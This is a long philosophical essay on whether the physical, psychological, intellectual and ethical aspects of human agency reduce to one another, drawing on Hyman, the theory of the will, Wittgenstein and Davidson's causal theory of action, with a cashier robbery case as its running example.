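# Can the Physical, Psychological, Intellectual and Ethical Aspects of Agency Be Reduced to One Another?

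## The four questions about an action, and what a reduction would be

Philosophers of action ask what distinguishes doing something from having something happen to you, and how doing something relates to intending it, having a reason for it and doing it voluntarily. For about three centuries, a common answer was that all of these have a single source, an act of will. In *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015), John Hyman argues that human agency has four irreducibly different aspects, and that the idea of a will conflated them. Other philosophers think that one of the four explains the rest. An ordinary robbery illustrates the disagreement.

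A man points a pistol at a shop cashier and tells her to empty the till. She hands him the money. Did she move her hand? What did she intend? For what reason did she do it? Did she do it voluntarily? The first three questions are easy to answer. She moved her hand, she intended to give him the money, and her reason was that he would otherwise shoot her. The fourth is harder. In most judgments in duress cases, courts deny that such a person acts voluntarily, as the legal scholar Dennis Patterson reports in Jotwell (2017), though some jurists reply that a threat influences a choice without abolishing it. Suppose for now that the courts are right.

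The story can change in small ways. Perhaps the robber fires into the ceiling, and the cashier flinches and knocks a tray of coins to the floor. Or he loses patience, grips her wrist and pushes her hand against the button that opens the till. Or everything happens as in the original story, except that the pistol is a toy and she thinks it is real.

| Case | Did she move her hand? | What did she intend? | For what reason? | Voluntarily? |
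|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gun | Yes | To hand over the money | That he would shoot her otherwise | No |
| She flinches | Yes, in a sense | Nothing | None | No |
| The robber moves her hand | No, he did | Nothing | None | No |
| Toy gun | Yes | To hand over the money | Disputed | No |

For the flinch, the answer is only a qualified "yes". The coins fell because of her and nobody else touched them, but the flinch is not her doing in quite the way that handing over the notes is. Philosophers disagree about such cases. Hyman, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, counts pulling up a blanket in one's sleep as an action, while Buckareff (2016), in a review also titled *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, doubts that murmuring in one's sleep is one.

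When the robber moves her hand, the force comes from outside her body. Jennifer Hornsby, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (1998), imagines a case where it comes from the person's own muscles. Wires are attached to her nerves, so that her muscles contract and her finger moves whenever somebody else decides that it should. Hornsby denies that this person moves her finger. So a movement does not count as a person's action just because it starts in her own muscles.

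The toy gun alters only the answer about reasons. "He would have shot her" is now false, and Hyman holds, as Buckareff reports, that something that is not the case cannot explain why anything else is the case. Her reason could instead be that she believed he would shoot her, which is true, but when she opened the till she was thinking about the gun, not her own beliefs. There is a real dispute about whether she acted for a false reason or only took herself to have a reason. Her fear was the same as it would have been with a real pistol, and on Hyman's account, whether people act voluntarily can depend on whether they believe they have an alternative.

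### Four families of concepts

Each question belongs to one aspect of agency. An aspect, which Hyman calls a "dimension", is a family of concepts for describing what people do. The physical concepts include agent, power, cause and change. The psychological concepts are desire, aim and intention, the intellectual ones are reason, knowledge and belief, and the ethical ones are voluntariness and choice. All four aspects can apply to a single act of handing over money.

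Hyman's names for the four aspects matter less than the concepts. In *Replies to My Critics*, Hyman (2018) says that "conative" would do as well as "psychological", and "rational" as well as "intellectual". "Physical" is perhaps his most misleading label, because it does not mean "made of matter". The physical aspect also covers changes brought about by institutions, since these involve the same concepts of agent and cause. Hyman therefore sees no need for the further, "metaphysical" dimension that Hornsby's comments on his book suggested. He does not think his list is complete. He regards the social and political dimensions of agency as equally important, but picks out these four because the traditional idea of a will combined them.

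Hyman defines the physical aspect of action very broadly, as bringing about a change. When Paul melts a knob of butter, Paul is the agent, exercising an active power, or ability to cause change. The butter is the patient, with a passive power, or liability to undergo change. An agent in this sense doesn't need a mind. A bird's gizzard grinds seeds and the wind bends a branch, and Hyman points out that "grind" and "bend" mean the same there as they do when applied to a cook or a blacksmith. But the choice of verb can also settle a question about a second aspect of an action. "Cain killed Abel" means only that Cain caused Abel's death, whereas "Cain murdered Abel" adds that he did so wickedly or unlawfully.

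The word "reason" is also ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), most philosophers who write on the subject begin by separating normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. The cashier's question concerns her motivating reason. In a looser sense, a reason is whatever explains something. The bang is the reason she flinched in this sense, though she had no motivating reason for flinching.

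Buckareff quotes Hyman's rough formula that someone does a thing voluntarily if and only if she does not do it out of ignorance or compulsion. Something that fails this test need not be involuntary in the everyday sense, which covers things a person cannot control, such as blinking. A conscript does not join the army voluntarily, but his joining is not involuntary in the way a blink is. The same is true of the cashier with the notes in her hand, though her flinch is involuntary in the everyday sense.

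### Active, passive and inactive

Agent and patient are roles, and the same person can occupy both. A boxer is the agent of the punch he lands and the patient of the punch he takes. If the robber frogmarches the cashier to the back room, she is the patient of his action and the agent of her own walking.

The distinction between activity and passivity is different from the distinction between what is voluntary and what is not. Hyman thinks that the mistake of treating everything a person actively does as voluntary, and everything she passively undergoes as not voluntary, has shaped the whole modern debate. Suppose that the cashier in the robbery is in league with the robber, and lets him push her hand onto the button so that the security camera will clear her. He still moves her hand, so she is as passive as she was before, but this time voluntarily. People also undergo surgery voluntarily,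 and a small child may or may not go along with being picked up. The idea of consent depends on voluntary passivity, which is why Hyman mentions the law of rape. Activity is also often not voluntary. Someone who crosses a garden and treads on an ant without noticing takes the step voluntarily, but does not kill the ant voluntarily.

Passivity also differs from inactivity. A passive person undergoes a change that something else brings about, while an inactive person causes no change. The cashier who stands still and leaves the alarm alone is inactive but not passive, because nobody is moving her. If she goes limp and the robber carries her out, she is both inactive and passive, whereas she was active and passive when she was frogmarched. Inactivity, like activity, can be voluntary or not. The cashier may leave the alarm alone because she is the robber's friend or because he has a gun.

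Under Hyman's definition, holding one's breath is not an action, however deliberate it is, because it prevents a motion instead of causing one. He accepts this awkward result to keep the model simple, and admits that the model distinguishes actions more sharply than ordinary speech does. The result also means that a person can intend and carry out something that is not an action in the physical sense.

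### Three grades of reduction

To reduce one thing to another is, from the word's Latin root, to bring it back to the other. A reduction does not normally deny that the first thing exists. If thoughts reduce to brain states and brain states are real, then thoughts are real too. A reduction also does not have to lead towards physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* gives the example of Bishop Berkeley, who reduced tables and chairs to collections of ideas. For the four aspects, a reduction would explain what falls under one family of concepts wholly in terms of another family. Everybody agrees that the families are connected, but connections alone do not make a reduction. Ignorance, for instance, belongs with knowledge and belief, and it bears directly on whether someone acts voluntarily.

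Claims of this kind come in three grades.

The most modest reductive claim is that two concepts apply to the same cases. Carbonell's *Intentional is not voluntary* discusses one half of such a claim, that whatever someone does intentionally she also does voluntarily. If this thesis and its converse were both true, the two concepts would apply to exactly the same actions.

A more ambitious claim is that one concept can define the other. John Stuart Mill, in a passage that Hyman quotes, defined an action as "the state of mind called a volition, followed by an effect". This definition is only partly psychological, because "effect" is a causal term and so belongs to the physical family. Hyman's own definition, that to act is to cause a change, is not reductive either, as he says himself, because he does not think that cause and change are simpler ideas than action. He calls the definition "connective",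 a term from P. F. Strawson, because it shows how several equally abstract concepts are related. A definition reduces one concept to others only if we can understand the others without already understanding the first.

In the third grade, facts of one kind explain facts of another, whereas the second grade concerned meanings. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel wrote that once we know in detail the physical, chemical and physiological conditions in which headaches occur, we shall have an explanation of headaches. Nobody supposes that the word "headache" means a condition of the nerves, and a child can use it correctly without knowing any physiology. So an explanation can succeed where a definition would fail. Similarly, someone might say that the cashier hands over the money intentionally because a certain desire and a certain belief cause her hand to move, whatever the word "intentionally"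 means.

Nagel connected the vocabularies of two theories with "bridge principles", statements of the form "this applies if and only if that does". He allowed that such a statement might rest on a connection of meaning, a stipulation or an empirical fact. Because the form is the same in all three cases, we cannot tell from it alone what grade of reduction we have.

### What a mismatch proves, and what a match does not

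The cashier hands over the money intentionally but, if the judges are right, not voluntarily. According to Carbonell, such cases are Hyman's main argument against the thesis that doing something intentionally entails doing it voluntarily. One case where one concept applies and the other does not is enough to show that they are different concepts, however often they apply together.

Voluntariness might still have a longer psychological definition. A defender could propose that a person acts voluntarily when she acts intentionally and her motive is not a wish to escape serious harm. This gives the right answer about the cashier but the wrong one about a patient who takes a nasty medicine to escape a deadly illness, since he usually takes it voluntarily. The defender could then rule out only the wish to escape harm that another person wrongly threatens. That definition fits both cases, but "wrongly"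 is an ethical word, so the definition is no longer purely psychological. Two or three failures do not show that every repair must end this way, so the question remains open.

A stronger argument would need two cases that are alike in every psychological respect but differ in voluntariness. Such a pair would rule out any definition of voluntariness in psychological terms. The real gun and the toy gun are not such a pair, because the two cashiers want, intend and believe the same things and are equally unfree to refuse. The cases may support a similar argument about reasons, though. If a motivating reason has to be a fact, the first cashier has a reason that the second lacks, even though their desires, intentions and beliefs are the same.

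A perfect match between two aspects of agency would not show that one reduces to the other. In a stock philosophical example, every creature with a heart has kidneys and every creature with kidneys has a heart, yet having a heart does not consist in having kidneys. A match holds equally in both directions, whereas a reduction runs in only one, because the reducing side must be more basic. Even then, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reduction points out, one can accept that a bodily state is more fundamental than a pain and still deny that the pain reduces to it. A reduction must also explain one side in terms of the other, and that explanation is missing in both cases.

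A match may also come from a poor choice of examples. Hyman uses this to explain why philosophers from Hobbes to Mill treated all action as voluntary. They thought mostly about people moving their own limbs, which people are seldom unaware of doing, and not about actions like unknowingly crushing ants underfoot, which are not voluntary. Nearly every case they considered was therefore voluntary.

Four positions differ on how the aspects of agency relate. The will-based view holds that a single mental act of willing makes a movement intentional, voluntary and the person's own. The psychological view, which includes the causal theory of action, holds that an event is an action because the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. The reason-based view holds that the capacity to act in the light of reasons unifies human agency and explains its other aspects. Hyman's distinctness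 view holds that none of the four aspects reduces to another.

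## The view that an act of will explains all four

According to the will-based view, the cashier wills her hand to move before it moves. Philosophers called this mental act a volition. Hyman calls the view the "modern theory of the will". In Jotwell, Patterson traces it from Descartes through the British empiricists to Bentham and Mill.

In his *System of Logic* (1843), Mill defines an action as a volition followed by an effect. For example, he forms the purpose of immediately moving his arm, and the arm moves as a result, unless it is tied or paralysed. Mill calls the purpose "the volition or intention", as if these were two names for the same thing.

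### One volition, four answers

Mill's model answers all four questions about the cashier. It counts her as having moved her hand because her volition caused the movement. When the robber pushes her hand, the volition is his, and when she flinches, there is no volition. She intended whatever she willed, since a volition is always a volition to do something in particular. Her reason was the motive that moved her will, which was her fear of the gun. She acted voluntarily because the movement came from her own volition.

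So a single mental event separates the cases in which she hands over the money from the flinch and the pushed hand. But the answer about her reason depends on the motive behind the volition, so the act of will is not the whole explanation. The answer about voluntariness is also the opposite of the one most courts give. Hobbes accepted that answer. In *Leviathan* (1651) he writes that a man who throws his goods into the sea, for fear that his ship will sink, does so "very willingly", and could refuse if he wanted to.

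### What a volition was supposed to be

The theorists of the will disagreed about what a volition is. Descartes, in *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), divides thoughts into actions and passions of the soul. He identifies the actions with our volitions, which makes volition the soul's only activity, or at least its main one. Hobbes rejected the immaterial soul and defined the will as the last appetite or aversion in deliberation, the one that leads directly to action. On his view, animals that deliberate have wills too.

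Locke thought that this confused willing with desiring. Someone I cannot refuse may make me try to persuade a third person of something, and I may will to say the words while wanting them to fail. The legal theorist John Austin later returned to something like Hobbes's position. In his lectures on jurisprudence, a volition is a desire for a bodily movement, and the movement follows the desire immediately. On this account the cashier wills only the movements of her arm and hand. She also intends the robber to have the money, so Austin's volitions cover less than her intentions do.

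Hume and Reid disagreed about whether we find any power in our volitions. Hume says in his *Treatise* that the will is nothing but an impression we feel when we knowingly give rise to a new movement or thought. In the *Enquiry* (1748) he says that a man whose leg is newly paralysed often tries at first to move it, and is as conscious of commanding it as a healthy man is. Since the paralysed man has no power over his leg, Hume concludes that neither man is conscious of a power. Wood, in *Hume and the Metaphysics of Agency*, attributes to Hume the claim that volition occurs independently of action, which fits this example well. Reid thought that a volition is a determination that the agent herself brings about by exercising an active power, and that only beings with understanding and will have such powers.

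Bentham fits awkwardly into this tradition. In a footnote to his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he says he avoids the word "voluntary" because it is so ambiguous. It can mean that the will had any part in the act, that no painful motive determined the will, or that nobody else suggested the motive. The cashier acts voluntarily only in the first sense. So Bentham, one of the philosophers whom Hyman accuses of confusing intention with voluntariness, had noticed that "intentional" and "voluntary" don't always apply to the same acts, although he still explained each sense of "voluntary" by what had happened to the will.

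### Descartes's argument

Descartes has an argument for the view that does not depend on our noticing any volitions. His rule is that we should attribute to the body alone anything in us that could also exist in an inanimate body, and to the soul anything we cannot conceive of a body as having. Inanimate bodies can be as hot as ours and can move in as many ways, so heat and movement belong to the body. A living body therefore differs from a dead one as a wound-up watch differs from a broken one. He concludes that only thoughts belong to the soul.

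If a person is also, strictly speaking, her soul, a simple thing whose whole nature is to think, then no movement of her hand can itself be something she does. The movement can reveal her agency only because it stems from one of her thoughts. Some movements, such as the cashier's flinch, do not stem from thought in this way. Descartes's example is a blink. When a friend thrusts his hand towards our eyes in fun, we find it hard to keep them open, even though we know he will not hurt us. Because the eyes close against our will, Descartes concludes that the body's mechanism closes them without the soul.

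This argument would be hard to resist if a person were a simple thinking thing, as Descartes believed. But if the cashier is a human being, with hands as well as thoughts, then moving her hand can be something she does in its own right, and not just an effect of something else she does. Rejecting Descartes's picture of a person therefore removes the proof that there must be volitions. They might still exist, and some philosophers think we can find them by looking at cases in which the movement fails.

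### Landry's patient

In 1855 the French physician Octave Landry described a patient who had lost the sense of his movements. With his eyes closed, the patient could move a limb when asked, but he could not tell how large the movement was, or even whether it had happened. In a passage that William James quotes in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), Landry reports that when he blocked a movement the patient intended, the patient did not notice and supposed that his limb was where he had meant to put it.

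One argument for volitions starts from this case. The patient did something, because he tried to move his limb. Since the limb did not move, what he did was not the movement. Everything seemed the same to him as when he succeeded, so he presumably did the same thing then too. When the limb does move, there must therefore be both an inner act of willing and the movement it causes.

This argument has a gap, because Landry stopped the limb without paralysing it. The patient's muscles may well have been pulling against the restraint, in which case what the patient did was not purely mental. Paralysis is a better case, but James points out that even a man who tries harder to lift a palsied arm frowns, heaves his chest and clenches his other fist. *Acting, Willing and Trying* takes this kind of reply further and interprets tryings as ordinary bodily movements, even in patients with paralysed or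 anaesthetised limbs.

James explains the patient's mistake differently. In an experiment he describes, you lay your palm on a table with the forefinger over the edge, bent back as far as it will go, and try without looking to bend its last joint. The joint does not bend, but it seems to you that it does. James thinks that willing a movement has so regularly come before the feeling of having moved that the willing now produces the feeling. He explains in the same way how people who have lost a leg can feel themselves wiggling their toes. If he is right, the patient's false belief is an effect of habit, and we can learn little from it about how normal movements begin.

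James accepted that the patient had willed to move, because he thought willing is complete whether or not anything follows. When he wills to write, to sneeze, or to make a distant table slide towards him, only the writing happens, but he has willed equally well each time. But James also thought that willing, in the simplest cases, is just having an idea of how the movement will feel, with no competing idea to stop it, and that no further act is needed. So the case supports the conclusion that someone can try to move and fail without knowing it, but it doesn't show that a separate act of will precedes every successful movement.

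### Inert matter

Many philosophers believed in volitions despite this uncertain evidence. Hyman traces their belief to Locke's account of where we get the idea of active power. Locke observes that when one ball strikes another, the first loses as much motion as the second gains, so it only passes motion on and does not produce any. But we find that we can move parts of our own bodies that were at rest "barely by a thought of the mind". On this account, voluntary action is, strictly speaking, the only real action.

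Hyman replies that motion is not the kind of thing that can be handed over. A bus driver who takes children from a school to a playing field delivers the very same children, but it makes no sense to ask whether the second billiard ball has received the very same motion that the first one lost. Locke might reply instead that the total quantity of motion stays the same. But then only something that increased the total would count as producing motion, and every action would be a miracle. People can no more perform miracles by willing than billiard balls can by colliding, so Locke's argument would remove action from nature altogether rather than confine it to the mind.

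Hyman thinks Locke didn't follow it through because he held a picture of human beings that was not yet fully naturalised. Buckareff quotes Hyman as calling the combination of this picture and the idea of inert matter a "double misconception".

This explains Locke well and refutes his argument that only minds really act, but it leaves open whether human beings act by willing. Someone could agree with Hyman that soap and gizzards are agents and still think that a person moves her hand by a volition. The diagnosis also fits some members of the tradition badly. Hobbes believed that matter was inert, but he thought that people were material and that animals had wills. Hume denied that we discover any power in our volitions. Both still included volitions in their accounts of action. Buckareff complains, with some justice, that Hyman does not examine any current theory of the will closely.

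One of Hyman's objections does not depend on history. A man may let himself fall asleep when he could have stayed awake, or he may fall asleep despite trying to stay awake. He falls asleep voluntarily only in the first case, but tiredness is probably the cause in both. So being voluntary cannot consist in being caused by a volition. Locke's own best-known example supports this conclusion. A man wakes up in a locked room with somebody he has longed to see, and gladly stays. Locke says that he stays voluntarily, although he would have stayed whatever he had willed.

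### Are volitions voluntary?

The most famous objection is Gilbert Ryle's, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). On this theory, an action is voluntary because it comes from a volition, and Ryle asks whether the volition is itself voluntary. If it is, by the same theory it must come from an earlier volition, and so on without end. If it is not, and the cashier cannot help willing to hand over the money, then it is absurd to call her handing it over voluntary. Audi, in *Volition, Intention, and Responsibility*, mentions a similar worry that if the will is treated as an agent with acts of its own, those acts might need further volitions to explain them.

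Ryle also complained that nobody reports having volitions. People cannot say how many they performed before lunch, or whether they were quick or slow. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, whose *Act and Crime* (1993) is the subject of Audi's article, has a reasonable answer. When we learn a skill we have to attend to each movement, and later we string the movements together without attending to them. The states that cause them may still be there after our awareness of those states has faded. This shows that volitions could exist, but gives little reason to believe that they do.

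The regress is more serious, but Hobbes and Locke had recognised it long before Ryle. Hobbes wrote in 1640 that the will is not voluntary, since a man can no more say that he will will than that he "will will will". Locke rejected the question whether we are free to will because it sets off an endless series of wills. Both would have accepted the second half of Ryle's dilemma, that volitions are not voluntary, and denied that it leads to absurdity. If "voluntary" means "coming from the will", it describes what volitions produce and need not describe volitions themselves, just as a signature can make a cheque valid without itself being signed.

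Twentieth-century defenders of volitions mostly tried instead to stop the regress by saying that a volition is active in itself. H. A. Prichard held that to act just is to will something, and that willing is its own kind of activity, which we cannot analyse further. Hugh McCann argued that volitions are actions by nature and need nothing else to make them so. Carl Ginet held that a volition has an "actish" quality, meaning that it feels to the person as if she is producing it, and that this distinguishes it from a thought that merely comes to her.

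But if a volition can be a person's own doing without a further volition behind it, why can't moving her hand be too? McCann and Ginet fairly reply that a hand can move without anybody moving it, whereas a volition must be somebody's willing. So it makes sense to ask what must be added to a hand's movement to make it somebody's doing, but not to ask the same of a volition. This position is respectable, but it is no longer a reduction, because it treats activity as basic and locates it in the mind without explaining it.

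Acts of will do worse at explaining voluntariness. The cashier's volition is hers, but she wills to hand over the money because of the gun. According to the courts, this makes her act not voluntary even though it came from a volition, while according to Hobbes it makes no difference. The volition is present on both views, so we can't use it to decide between them. Similarly, someone can sign a cheque because of a threat, and a second signature would not settle whether they did. The regress survives in this form, which doesn't require an infinite series of volitions. We can ask about any volition whether the person was compelled to have it, and pointing to an act of will never answers the question.

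### Wittgenstein on willing

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (sections 611 to 628), Wittgenstein argues against the idea that willing is something separate from what we do. He rejects the tempting view that willing is just an experience, which comes when it comes, because we raise our arms rather than wait for them to go up. He also rejects the opposite view, that willing is a special way of producing the movement, because when I raise my arm I normally use no means to make it rise. If willing is not a sort of wishing, he concludes, it must be the action itself.

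His student Elizabeth Anscombe makes a similar point in *Intention*. As *Elizabeth Anscombe and the Classical Will* explains, she thought that the only sense we can give to willing something to happen is staring at it and willing it to move. This describes James and his table, but not how the cashier moves her hand.

Wittgenstein then compares my raising my arm with the arm's merely going up, and asks what remains of the first once we take away the second. Moore thinks a volition is left over. Wittgenstein's remarks suggest that there may be no such ingredient, and he notes that voluntary movement is marked by a lack of surprise. Hyman answers that what is left over is the fact that I made my arm go up, which is not a mental event. This is true, but it tells us little about what making it go up consists in.

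Section 624 is about a case very like Landry's. A man in a laboratory, with his eyes shut and an electric current running through his arm, says that he is moving the arm up and down, though it is still. We are inclined to say that he has the special feeling of making that movement. Wittgenstein tells the reader to move an arm with closed eyes and try to believe that it is still and that there are only some odd feelings in the muscles and joints, which is very hard to do. His point seems to be that we don't normally infer from a feeling that we are moving. If that is right, we can learn little about normal movement from the patient's mistake.

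### Trying instead of willing

In 1980 Brian O'Shaughnessy and Jennifer Hornsby each defended a theory that replaces the mysterious volition with the familiar notion of trying. Candlish and Wilson (1988) compare the two theories in *Moving*. Both begin with a case of unexpected paralysis, in which a woman sets out to raise her arm and is surprised when it doesn't move. The natural explanation of her surprise is that she tried to raise it. She would have tried in the same way if the arm had gone up, so trying is present in successful actions as well.

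Wittgenstein had already objected that when I raise my arm I do not usually try to raise it. Defenders of the view reply that we mention trying only when there is some question of failure or difficulty, but that someone may have tried even when it would be odd to say so. Hyman cannot easily object to this reply, because he uses the same argument, which he takes from Paul Grice, to defend his own claim that a woman who simply moves her hand causes it to move.

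The harder question is how the trying is related to the movement. Hornsby holds that the action is the trying, which causes the arm to rise. On this view, the trying is an event in the brain, so the woman has finished raising her arm before anything has happened in her muscles. Candlish and Wilson think this would seem absurd to anyone not in the grip of a theory. Hyman adds that we can see people raise their arms but cannot see events in their nervous systems. Hornsby suggested that perhaps we see the action in seeing its effects. Hyman answers that we do not see an engine's pistons move in seeing the car accelerate.

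O'Shaughnessy avoids this by saying that the action spreads outwards from the brain to the surface of the body, and so includes the rising of the arm. But he also says that the striving comes before the rising of the arm and causes it, and that nothing can cause an event that it includes. Candlish and Wilson show that he contradicts himself because he uses "striving" both for the whole process and for its first part. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, proposes instead that raising an arm consists of two actions, the person's trying and the brain's sending signals to the muscles.

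None of these theories leads to an infinite regress, because nobody has to try to try. But they explain less than the old theory was meant to. The frightened cashier and a cashier who is secretly working with the robber both try to hand over the money. Trying may be part of what makes each woman's hand movement her own, and we can learn something about her intention from what she is trying to do. But we can't tell from this which of them acts voluntarily.

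Moore's version gives up even more of the original view. He takes volitions to be "bare intentions" that put our wider plans into effect by aiming at the simplest bodily movements we know how to make. Audi doubts that intentions can trigger movements, because an intention is a state that may last for years without having any effect, while a trigger has to happen at a particular time. He suggests that Moore would do better to identify volitions with tryings. But Moore's choice has one clear advantage over Prichard's, which is that intending to do something is not an act, so we don't have to ask what further act makes us intend it. A theory of this kind explains action by intention and has little need for a separate act of will.

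## The view that intention makes something an action

In the causal theory of action, an action still has a mental cause, but the cause is an ordinary state of mind instead of a volition. The cashier wants not to be shot and believes handing over the money will save her. If that desire and belief cause her hand to move, and do so in the right way, she hands over the money intentionally.

Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form in two papers, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) and "Agency" (1971), both reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In 1963 many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. Even in "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" (from *Reasons, actions, and the will*), they denied that the decision caused the kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone to overturn this view.

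### Reasons as causes

According to Davidson, a person who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He calls this attitude and belief together her primary reason. Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles, economic prejudices and passing urges, and a person can have one without thinking the action good. In Davidson's example, a man may want all his life to drink a can of paint without ever believing that it would be worth doing, even when he gives in.

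Davidson argues that the pair must be a cause because someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose that the cashier also has a grudge against the shop's owner and has often thought of giving away his takings. Her grudge and her fear would each make sense of her handing over the money, but perhaps she acted only out of fear. Since both fit the action, we can't tell from the fit alone which one she acted on. Davidson's answer is that her fear caused her to hand over the money and her grudge did not. She could be wrong about which motive caused her action. In one of Davidson's examples, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and the poisoner may be mistaken about which motive led to the act.

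Davidson admitted that this argument would fail if somebody could explain the "because" in "she did it because she was afraid" without mentioning causes. His opponents thought there had to be such an explanation. A. I. Melden argued that a desire to turn on the light cannot cause the act, because a cause must be logically distinct from its effect and we cannot say what the desire is without mentioning turning on the light. Davidson replied that whether one event causes another does not depend on how we describe them. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true, but the fire still had a cause.

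The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had a different worry. Causes seem to involve general laws, but when we say that someone did something because of a threat, we do not imply that she would do the same again. Davidson agreed that no strict law connects threats with obedience, but he argued that causation only requires some law that covers the two events under some description, which may be physical or neurological. For example, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* may have caused the catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, but nobody looks for a law about events reported on those pages.

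Davidson thinks that the mental events that cause our actions are also physical events, but that no strict laws apply to them as mental events. So he does not expect psychology to reduce to physics. His account of agency, however, seems to reduce agency to psychology.

### Spilling the coffee

Someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson thinks this person has done one thing, which we can describe in four ways. The person had a reason for turning on the light but none for alerting the prowler, so an action can be intentional under some descriptions but not others. Similarly, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras but does not intentionally kill Polonius, although they are the same man.

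In "Agency", Davidson uses this point to separate a person's actions from things that merely happen to her. He imagines three ways of spilling coffee: I may spill it on purpose, I may empty my cup on purpose, wrongly thinking it contains tea, or you may jiggle my hand. We can correctly say each time that I spilled the coffee, but when you jiggle my hand, the spilling is not my action. When I mistake the coffee for tea, the spilling is my action even though I did not spill the coffee intentionally, because I intentionally spilled what was in the cup, and that was the same event as spilling the coffee.

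Davidson concludes that a person is the agent of an event if and only if what she did was intentional under some description. This explains why many mistakes are actions. Nobody can misread a sign intentionally, but misreading a sign is still reading it, and people read signs intentionally. A naval officer who sinks the *Bismarck* with a torpedo, thinking it is the *Tirpitz*, is the agent of the sinking because he fired the torpedo intentionally. He would not have been the agent if he had fallen against the firing button when a wave hit his ship.

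Davidson says that if I trip over a rug while walking intentionally to breakfast, my tripping is not an action. He reasons that my walking caused me to trip, and an event is not identical with what it causes. The criterion also gives the expected answers about the robbery, since the cashier's flinch is not intentional under any description, and neither is the movement of her hand when the robber pushes it.

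When a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear, she has nothing left to do once she has moved her hand, because the poison then causes his death. Davidson therefore identifies the killing with the movement of her hand, and concludes that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". In 1979 he added that this sentence is true but misleading out of context. By his argument, even moving the earth is no more than moving one's body, although it sounds like more. The view also seems to imply that the queen has killed the king while he is still alive. Davidson later gave up his first solution to this puzzle about timing.

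### Which aspects the theory merges

On this view, something is the agent of an event only if it intends something in it, so neither the wind nor a sleeper who pulls up a blanket is an agent in Davidson's sense. But the cashier who deliberately holds her breath does act, because Davidson counts intentional omissions as actions. Hyman defines action as causing a change, so on his definition the wind and the sleeper act and the cashier does not.

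Davidson argues that human agents differ from the wind. Suppose Jones swings a bat, the bat hits a ball and the ball breaks a window. We say that Jones broke the window, but not that the bat did. Joel Feinberg called this the "accordion effect", because we can stretch a description of what a person did to include its consequences. The argument is weaker than it looks, since we do say that the ball broke the window. Davidson treats this as shorthand for saying that the ball's motion broke it, but he needs a further reason to treat Jones differently.

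Davidson did not think he had reduced agency to intention. In "Agency", he wrote that his criterion explains something obscure by something more obscure, and he looked for a mark of agency that did not mention intention, but gave up the search. We get a reduction only if we combine "Agency" with his 1963 paper. Agency would then depend on intention, and intention on which beliefs and desires cause the movement. This would leave no separate concept of an agent, though the account still would not be purely psychological, since cause is one of the physical concepts.

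The theory also identifies a person's reason with her state of mind. If I tread on your toes because you trod on mine, Davidson says my belief that you did so explains my action, whether or not the belief is true. On this view, a cashier facing a toy gun has the same reason as a cashier facing a real one. Hyman denies this.

Davidson later came to think intention was harder to explain than he had supposed. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything about it, so an intention cannot just be a feature of something she does. Many of his successors treated intention as a separate step in the causation of action. On the standard version that Buckareff describes, beliefs and desires cause an intention, which causes the action.

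### The climber

In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement and would have made sense of it as an action, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

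In another case, which Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman at least fires the gun intentionally, whereas the climber does nothing intentionally, so the climber's case threatens the account of agency itself. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, reviews the main attempts to repair the theory and thinks Davidson was right to despair of them.

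Adding further mental states does not help. If the climber also wants to loosen his hold, or even intends to do so now, that want or intention could unnerve him too. A detailed plan looks more promising for the gunman, who planned to kill with a bullet and not with pigs, but Keil points out that every action departs from the agent's plan in ways she did not foresee. He compares plans to novels. If Flaubert does not tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, nothing settles the question, and a plan likewise leaves many details open. Events may fill in those details harmlessly or bizarrely, and we may not be able to tell from the plan which they have done.

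Myles Brand proposed that the mental state must cause the bodily process immediately, with nothing in between. This rules out the climber's nervousness, but it may also rule out many ordinary intentional movements, since there can be gaps between the mental state and the movement. John Bishop doubted that the idea of an immediately preceding cause makes any more sense than the idea of the next point on a line.

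Alfred Mele appeals to guidance to solve this problem. In a normal action, an intention starts the motor signals and the body's control system keeps the movement on course, whereas the climber's nerves deprive him of control over his hands. Mele imagines agents whose motor control shuts down whenever something interferes with this guidance, and he leaves open whether human beings are built this way. Keil objects that although the climber has clearly lost control, it is hard to say what control is without already mentioning an agent who exercises it. A system that corrects movements can be described without mentioning an agent, but such a system presumably also works when a sleeper pulls up a blanket. The causal theorist therefore has to say when the intention guides the movement. *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* argues that current theories of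 how intentions connect with the motor system all fail to settle this, and suggests that intentions may bias our actions instead of causing them.

Bishop, like Christopher Peacocke, requires that the movement be sensitive to the content of the intention, so that if the agent had intended something slightly different, her body would have moved differently to match. The climber's movement fails this test, because his hand would have opened in the same way if he had intended to slacken the rope by only an inch. Keil replies that this requirement goes beyond Davidson's theory, on which one event causes another however we describe them. That is true, but a causal theorist can give up that part of Davidson's view. McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, also looks for the fault in the causal relation. He argues that three well-known deviant chains break Stephen Yablo's rule that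 a cause should be proportional to its effect, including everything that matters to the effect and nothing else.

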